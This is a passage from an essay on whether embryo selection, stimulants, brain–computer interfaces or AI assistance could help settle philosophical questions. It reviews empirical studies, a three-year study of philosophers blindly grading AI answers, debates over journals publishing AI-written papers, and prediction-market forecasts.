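Five rounds of choosing one embryo in ten, at 11.5 points a round, would add about 57 points and take about two and a half years. With the 2019 score, they would add about 15. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* says the method could in theory raise traits by several standard deviations.

Nobody has yet had a child from human sperm or eggs made in this way. The estimated gains are also too high, because each round uses up some of the genetic variation and the score would become less reliable. Researchers build scores from people alive today, and after several rounds the embryos would have combinations of genes unlike anyone's in the original data. Selection might then favour embryos whose scores are wrongly high, much as a long search for mathematical methods can end up finding ones that exploit errors in the program that grades them. Clinics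 would also need many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them.

An IQ of 157 is not well defined either. The scale ranks people against others who took the test, and only about one person in 14,000 would score that high. A score higher than any in the comparison group is weak evidence of what the person could do.

### Whether IQ brings philosophical insight

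If everyone's IQ rose by 11.5 points, more than nine times as many people would score above 145 on the present scale, which could help science a great deal. Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) followed Americans who had exceptional mathematics scores in childhood and found that the highest scorers later produced more patents and scientific publications than others in the group with similar degrees. So measured ability seems to matter even at the top of the range, at least in fields where people can check the results.

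Philosophy has already had something like a trial of moderate enhancement. *SRG 4*, notes from a reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, reports that measured IQ rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century. That is 15 points over 50 years, more than perfect selection from ten embryos would give, yet philosophers did not converge on the mind–body problem over the same period. This isn't a clean test, because some of the rise probably reflects familiarity with the kind of puzzle in the tests, and universities were changing in many other ways. It still suggests that people shouldn't expect a gain of this size to settle much.

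A more direct approach is to test whether people who reason better answer philosophical questions differently. In *Great Minds do not Think Alike* (2022), the philosopher Nick Byrd tested about 1,300 people, including many philosophers, on trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. People who did better were more likely to prefer atheism to theism, for example. But most of the correlations between test scores and philosophical views disappeared once he accounted for factors such as education, numeracy and personality.

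The correlations that survive are hard to interpret. Good reasoners may tend to reject a view because it is false, or because they share a training or temperament that makes it unattractive to them. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to raise people's reasoning ability and see how their opinions changed, but no available method can yet raise it by enough.

### Drugs

Drugs would avoid the wait for a new generation. Students and professionals already take stimulants hoping to think better, usually drugs that doctors prescribe for attention disorders or sleepiness.

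In *Not So Smart?*, Bowman and colleagues (2023) gave 40 healthy volunteers methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), dextroamphetamine, modafinil or a placebo on different days. The volunteers then worked on the knapsack problem, in which they had to choose the most valuable combination of items that stayed under a weight limit. A greedy rule such as "take the most valuable item first" often fails, because one heavy item can leave no room for two lighter ones that are worth more together.

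The volunteers found the best combination about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change this. On the drugs, they spent longer and made more moves, but each move achieved less, and the average value of their final choices fell slightly. The drugs also narrowed and even reversed the differences between people, so those who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on a drug. Bowman and colleagues think the drugs made people try harder but search more randomly.

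Stimulants sometimes produce better results. In a 2017 trial, Franke and colleagues had 39 chess players take modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine or a placebo before rapid games against a computer. The players on stimulants thought for longer and lost more games on time. When the researchers excluded those games, modafinil and methylphenidate improved the results. Perhaps extra persistence helps experts who already know what to look for, but does less for people working on an unfamiliar puzzle.

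Philosophers rarely have a fifteen-minute time limit, so spending longer on a problem could be an advantage. But it's hard to argue that the free will debate has lasted over two thousand years because philosophers couldn't concentrate. If they are searching in the wrong places, a drug that helps them concentrate for longer won't fix that. A drug could also make an argument seem more convincing without making it any better, and a trial would miss this unless someone other than the participants graded the work.

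### Brain–computer interfaces

A brain–computer interface records brain activity and turns it into commands for a machine. The recent successes have been in restoring abilities that people lost to injury or disease.

Kunz and colleagues (2025) worked with four people with severe paralysis who had electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement. They imagined saying sentences, and a program worked out the words from a vocabulary of 125,000 with up to 74% accuracy. Jude and colleagues (2026) had two people with paralysis try to move their fingers as if typing, and one reached about 22 words a minute. This is a large gain for someone who can't speak or move, but a healthy person can already talk at 150 words a minute.

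Neither trial was designed to improve reasoning, and neither showed any sign of improving it. The closest result to enhancement is for memory. In 2018, Hampson and colleagues recorded activity in the hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories, in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes there for medical reasons. Stimulating the region with patterns based on each patient's successful recall improved their memory by about 35%. These were small tests on patients, many of whom already had poor memories, and remembering which picture you saw is very different from thinking of a new theory.

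A faster connection between the brain and a computer might not help much. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that people think and act at about 10 bits a second, whether they are typing, solving a Rubik's cube or playing a video game, while their senses take in roughly a billion bits a second. If thought itself is that slow, most of the connection's capacity would go unused. A philosopher could get an AI's opinion almost as quickly by reading it.

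An implant that gave people a new sense might be more interesting for the hard problem. Someone who had a kind of experience nobody had had before would know something about it that other people didn't. But if McGinn is right that introspection shows people their experiences without showing how these depend on the brain, a new kind of experience wouldn't help solve the problem.

### AI as an aid to human thinking

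Working with an AI system is the only one of these methods that millions of people already use every day. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. The experiments tested people alone, AI alone and the two together.

People with AI did better than people without it, by about 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse, by about 0.23, than whichever of the two was better alone. The outcome depended on which that was:

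| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who were good at identifying birds could tell when to trust the AI and when to overrule it. People judging hotel reviews were barely better than chance, so they were often wrong when they overruled the AI. Combining people with AI seemed to work better for tasks that involved making something, such as writing text, than for decisions, but only about a tenth of the comparisons involved making something.

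Newer trials with language models have found the same difficulty. In an experiment with 50 doctors by Goh and colleagues (2024), those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnosing written cases, against 74% for those who couldn't. GPT-4 scored much higher than either group when the researchers prompted it themselves. Bean and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,300 members of the British public to work out what was wrong with an imaginary patient. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose. They often left out important symptoms or failed to pick the right answer from the model's suggestions. Companies have since replaced all of these models, but people using better models can still leave out symptoms.

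Philosophers and AI may do better together than either would alone, as in the bird example. A philosopher who can recognise a good objection but didn't think of it would gain a lot from a model that produces fifty, even if most are bad. But if philosophers are more like the people reading hotel reviews, their corrections could make the AI's answer worse. Nobody can calculate which case applies to conceptual questions, because there is no answer key for scoring people, AI and the two together. Researchers could still have experts grade arguments from all three without telling them which was which.

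The most encouraging evidence that AI can give people new insight comes from chess. Schut and colleagues (2025) looked inside AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, for concepts that didn't seem to appear in human play. They kept the concepts they could teach to another program, then showed examples to four grandmasters. All four improved on new positions that used the same concepts. So people can learn at least some concepts that a machine found first. However, the researchers could grade answers against AlphaZero's choices, and everyone agreed about the rules of chess.

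### Whether AI help weakens unaided thinking

AI can improve people's work while they use it but leave them doing worse once it is taken away. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than students without one, but scored 17% lower than them on a later exam without AI. A third group used a version that gave hints designed by teachers instead of answers. These students did even better in practice and about as well on the exam as those who had never had AI.

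Adults seem to have the same problem. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete a task with an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant finished only slightly faster, and averaged 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Within the AI group, people who asked for explanations tended to score better than people who just asked for code, although they may have been more curious to begin with.

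Both experiments tested beginners, but there is some evidence that experts can lose skills they already have. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found at least one growth in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before the centres introduced it. The researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall.

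How much this matters depends on the skill. Few people regret being worse at long division since calculators became common, because calculators are reliable and their errors are easy to notice. Judging philosophical arguments is different, because the person's judgment is the only check on the model's output. A philosopher who asks a model for objections before looking for any herself may get a longer list but slowly lose the ability to tell which objections work. The Turkish results suggest she could avoid this by writing down her own objections first, then using the model to find what she missed.

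## What philosophers and forecasters say

Philosophers' opinions about AI are weaker evidence than tests of what it can do. Many philosophers have little experience with current models, and their careers could suffer if the models turned out to be good at philosophy. *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye et al., 2025) collected more useful opinions than most, because it questioned the same people for three years and had them grade AI answers blind.

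### Sixteen philosophers over three years

Meng and colleagues recruited 16 Chinese-speaking participants through social media in 2023. Nine were philosophy students, four were professors, two were independent scholars and one was an editor. The researchers followed the same procedure each year until 2025:

1. The participants filled in questionnaires about AI and gave an interview.
2. They proposed questions that they thought would best distinguish human answers from AI ones.
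3. Eleven philosophy professors answered one question each, and a language model answered all of them.
4. The participants graded the answers without knowing who had written them, using a rubric they had designed together.

In the 2023 interviews, one professor dismissed ChatGPT as a sophisticated parrot. By 2024 most participants accepted it as an assistant, for example to collect philosophers' definitions of the sublime, but thought they still had to do the real analysis themselves. By 2025 they readily agreed that AI was good at formal logic, and one thought it spotted formal fallacies more reliably than some students. But their objections had become more fundamental. A metaphysics professor said that AI could analyse Kant's "thing-in-itself" (reality as it is apart from how we experience it) but couldn't feel cut off from it, as people do when life frustrates them.

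Meanwhile, the grades they gave AI rose quickly.

| Year | Model | AI's average grade (out of 5) | Professors' average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the model scored higher than the professors on all six criteria. Its lead was largest on coherence (4.7 to 4.0) and smallest on originality (3.8 to 3.6). It still led by 4.1 to 3.7 on rigour, depth and originality alone, so good presentation doesn't explain its whole lead.

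These results are tentative. Meng and colleagues describe their statistical analysis as ongoing and give no margins of error. If the quality of individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.7, which is a guess, the average for 11 professors would have a margin of error of about 0.4. The overall lead in 2025 was 0.44, so it might be real, but the lead of 0.2 on originality could easily be due to chance. Participants received 40 yuan a year, or about $6, so the professors may not have tried very hard. The records are also slightly inconsistent, since the text implies that four people had dropped out by 2025 but the list of participants shows only two missing that year.

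Sixteen people are too few to show what philosophers in general think, and these sixteen volunteered online. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. The study does show that a group of philosophers can rate AI's work highly while doubting that it is really philosophy. Other philosophers have been sceptical too. *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024), based on interviews with 21 professional philosophers at 14 American departments, reports that they didn't find language models useful. But some had barely used one before trying GPT-4 during the interview, and companies have since released much better models.

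### Whether the philosophers moved the goalposts

In the version of the study published in 2026, Meng and other colleagues call the mismatch a "failure of expectation calibration", meaning that participants' beliefs about AI didn't keep up with their own grades. Weinberg offers a cynical interpretation, that the philosophers defensively moved the goalposts. The researchers suggest, more kindly, that using AI may have prompted the participants to spell out things they had valued all along, such as lived experience and a willingness to question their own concepts. Weinberg suspects that both explanations are partly true.

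One way to tell these apart is to ask whether an AI could meet the new standard. A student in the study said that profound answers challenge the premises of a question, while AI always works within the given framework. This claim is more precise than saying that AI lacks depth, and researchers could test it by having graders who don't know who wrote each answer mark whether it challenges an assumption in the question. If models did this as often as professors, the student would have to drop the claim or change the standard again.

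The demand that a philosopher must feel cut off from the thing-in-itself is different, because no blind test of the writing could show whether its author felt anything. Someone can sincerely hold this view, but it concerns what the author is like rather than how good the arguments are. It's hard to see why that would matter for defining knowledge. It matters most for consciousness, where an AI that had never experienced anything might not notice that a theory had left experience out.

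The cynical interpretation seems more plausible for originality. The participants chose originality as a criterion and gave AI slightly higher marks for it than they gave the professors, but in interviews they still treated originality as something only humans have. The difference is too small to show that AI was more original, but the marks don't support the claim that AI wasn't original at all.

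### Whether philosophy produces answers

Some philosophers object to the whole idea of using AI to solve philosophical problems. Kaufman, in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, a post that Brian Leiter published on his philosophy blog, complains that enthusiasts treat philosophy as a way to pile up truths. They ask who would care how a cure for cancer was found, as long as it worked. Kaufman gives several reasons why philosophy isn't like that:

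- People have disagreed about every significant philosophical subject for millennia, and theories return after their opponents have supposedly refuted them.
- Beauty, value, obligation and virtue presuppose human feelings and perceptions, which AI lacks.
- Philosophy is closer to literature than to science, so it matters whose voice and outlook a work expresses.
- Discussion with other people is an essential part of philosophy, not just a means to a result.

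Kaufman's first reason, which concerns truth, is a prediction that more work won't bring agreement. One commenter replies that philosophy's record suffers from a selection effect. Philosophers once argued about whether matter is made of atoms and whether the universe had a beginning, but people stopped calling these questions philosophical as they made progress on them. Chalmers thinks this explanation is only partly right, since the mind–body problem remained after the creation of psychology. Kaufman's prediction could well be true of human philosophers, but he needs a further argument to show that no other kind of mind could do better.

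His main example is also wrong. He says functionalism was a "dead letter" until excitement about AI revived it, but it was already the most popular theory of consciousness in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, before ChatGPT came out. Even if theories do keep coming back, that is nothing to be proud of, as the philosopher Galen Strawson points out in the comments.

A better reply is that philosophy can produce results without settling its main questions. The commenter A. B. Jimenez-Cordero gives the example of behaviourism, which identifies mental states with behaviour or dispositions to behave. Even if philosophers don't know whether it is false, they know it has trouble with Hilary Putnam's "super-spartans", imaginary people who feel pain but have trained themselves never to show it. Much of philosophy consists of testing a theory against objections, then testing variants of the theory against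 the same objections. Jimenez-Cordero expects AI to become superhuman at this, because the difficulty is mostly the number of combinations. That may be too optimistic, since somebody still has to judge which objections work, but this reply answers Kaufman's charge that enthusiasts must believe philosophy accumulates truths.

Kaufman's point about feelings concerns AI's competence, and it is strongest for questions like what makes a painting beautiful and weakest for questions like whether a set of axioms about fairness is consistent. The other two reasons concern the value of doing philosophy, so better models wouldn't weaken them. A person who reads Plato to enjoy his company loses nothing if an AI writes a better theory of justice, and a person who argues with friends about free will isn't hoping someone else will settle the argument. These reasons show that finding answers isn't philosophy's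 only purpose, but they don't show that AI can't find them. One commenter adds that even people who want truths may value working them out for themselves more than getting them faster.

Weinberg is more ambivalent than Kaufman. He doubts the focus on answers and efficiency in Clay's Pensatura project, and he worries about what such technology might one day replace. His doubts are most convincing when nobody needs an answer by a particular date. Clay, however, is thinking of a laboratory or government that has to make a decision that depends partly on ethics. If it has to decide by Friday how much authority to give an AI system, it will act on some answer, and a carefully argued one is probably better than a guess. The hard problem of consciousness itself has no such deadline, but doctors deciding how to treat an unresponsive patient do.

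### Whether a human author matters

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has a more practical reason to prefer human work, which Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* reports. In outline:

1. Readers don't have the time or expertise to check every argument fully, so they need evidence about which texts deserve their attention.
2. Experts choose their words carefully, and their choices reflect things they know without being able to state them.
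3. Approving an AI's text takes much less thought than writing one, and lets approximate wording slip through.
4. So the fact that an expert wrote a text is evidence that it is worth reading.

He concludes that journals should reject AI-written papers, though he doesn't oppose every use of AI in philosophical writing. He accepts that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, so his case is about trust. One commenter says that before AI, when he found a passage hard to follow, he assumed it made sense and was worth the effort, but he lacks that confidence with text by Claude. Such a reader would be unlikely to persevere with an AI's difficult theory of consciousness, even if it was correct.

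Another commenter, Dale Miller, objects that publication in a top journal is such strong evidence of quality that it hardly matters who wrote the paper. Whether he is right depends on how good the submissions are and how reliable the referees are. As an invented example, suppose 20% of papers by human experts deserve attention but only 2% of AI papers do, and that referees accept 80% of the deserving papers and 5% of the rest. Then 80% of the published human papers would deserve attention, but only about 25% of the published AI papers would, so authorship can still matter a lot after review. If AI papers became as good on average as human ones, the difference would disappear. Schwitzgebel's argument therefore depends on his claim that human experts think better than language models.

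A rule against AI papers would also be hard to enforce. Eli Alshanetsky warns in the comments that there is no public way to verify authorship, so journals would have to rely on authors' honesty and editors' hunches, and editors could favour people they already trust. Another commenter cites a study of 75,000 papers in which only 76 disclosed AI help.

Eva, Hadsell and Huitt take the opposing view in *Publishing Robots*, a draft paper that predates most of this debate. They argue that journals exist mainly to spread excellent philosophy, so if an AI writes an excellent paper, journals should strongly consider publishing it. They imagine Bob, who wakes up to find that he has written a brilliant paper in his sleep. Most people would agree that the editors should publish it, even though Bob put no conscious effort into it. The paper might mislead a hiring committee about how good Bob is when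 awake, but Eva and colleagues think it is up to the committee to deal with that.

The example is a good argument against the idea that a paper has value only if its author struggled to write it. But the editors already know that Bob's paper is excellent, and Schwitzgebel worries about how people find that out. If 10,000 people began submitting papers they had written in their sleep, most of them bad, editors would have a good reason to ask whether a paper was written while its author was awake.

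Eva and colleagues anticipate something like this. Under their "Sponsorship Model", at least one human would have to check an AI paper and vouch for it before a journal considered it. They also recommend limiting AI submissions, and suggest rules such as one AI paper per sponsor per year, at least three sponsors for each paper, or a one-year ban on sponsors submitting their own work to the same journal. The last rule is probably the best answer to Schwitzgebel. Vouching for a paper takes little effort, but a philosopher who gives up a year of submissions to a good journal must think the paper is worth it.

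Eva and colleagues think AI is unlikely to crowd humans out of the journals. If it did, they say, philosophers could spend more time teaching and talking, just as people still play chess although computers play it better. They seem right that people would still enjoy philosophy, but too relaxed about the loss of expertise, since philosophers learn to judge arguments partly by writing papers that other people criticise. They also don't want AI to do all the reviewing, because AI philosophy might then drift away from anything humans care about or can follow.

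### What forecasters expect

People can check forecasts later, unlike opinions about what philosophy is. In *Will an AI produce encyclopedia-worthy philosophy by 2026?*, a question on the site Manifold, traders bet play money on the result of a small experiment. Jacob Pfau planned to recruit three judges who had a philosophy degree or were studying for one. Each would read one original idea from an AI and three from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a respected online reference work, and rank the four by how impressed they would be if a peer had thought of them. The AI would pass if at least two judges did not rank its idea last.

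In mid-December 2025, a few weeks before the question was due to close, traders gave this a 16% chance.

That is surprisingly low for such an easy test. If the judges ranked the ideas at random, they would put the AI's idea last only a quarter of the time, and the AI would pass overall about 84% of the time, so a pass would be weak evidence that AI ideas belong in an encyclopedia. A failure would be more informative, because an AI whose ideas were as impressive as the others would fail only about 16% of the time. The traders seem to have expected the AI's ideas to be clearly worse, even though Pfau and the judges would select the most promising ones.

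Pfau made a rough estimate of his own. If p is the chance that the AI's idea beats a given encyclopedia idea, then its chance of passing with one judge is

q = 1 − (1 − p)³

and its chance of passing with at least two of the three is 3q² − 2q³. He guessed that p was about 25%, which gives an overall chance of around 60%, but he thought this was too high. One reason is that the formula treats the three comparisons as independent, while a weak idea would tend to lose all of them. Still, he considered the 10% that traders were offering at the time too low, and warned them that the result would be noisy.

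Manifold has a longer-range question, *By the end of 2028 will AI be able to write*, about whether an AI will write an original article that a prestigious philosophy journal accepts. In June 2025 traders gave it a 45% chance. The eligible journals include *Mind* and *Noûs*, so an acceptance would be more impressive than a pass from Pfau's judges. But the outcome depends on journals' rules as well as on AI's ability. If all the journals followed Schwitzgebel's advice, an AI could write excellent papers for years without an acceptance, unless somebody submitted one without disclosing that an AI wrote it.

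People who work on AI and philosophy have also revised their expectations. In 2021 and 2023, Clay and Ontiveros wrote about AI as a support for human philosophers and set aside systems that could do the core work themselves, which they thought were further off. Clay now says they were "not bullish enough". He has an incentive to think so because he is seeking funding for such a system, but he also knows more than most people about what current models can do as part of a large system. In their draft, Eva and colleagues doubted that AI would soon write full-length papers worth publishing. The *AI Philosophy Competition* should provide some evidence on that when its judges announce the results in January 2027.

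All these forecasts are about whether AI can impress philosophers or pass peer review. An AI could do both with a paper on the hard problem of consciousness that left its readers as divided as before.
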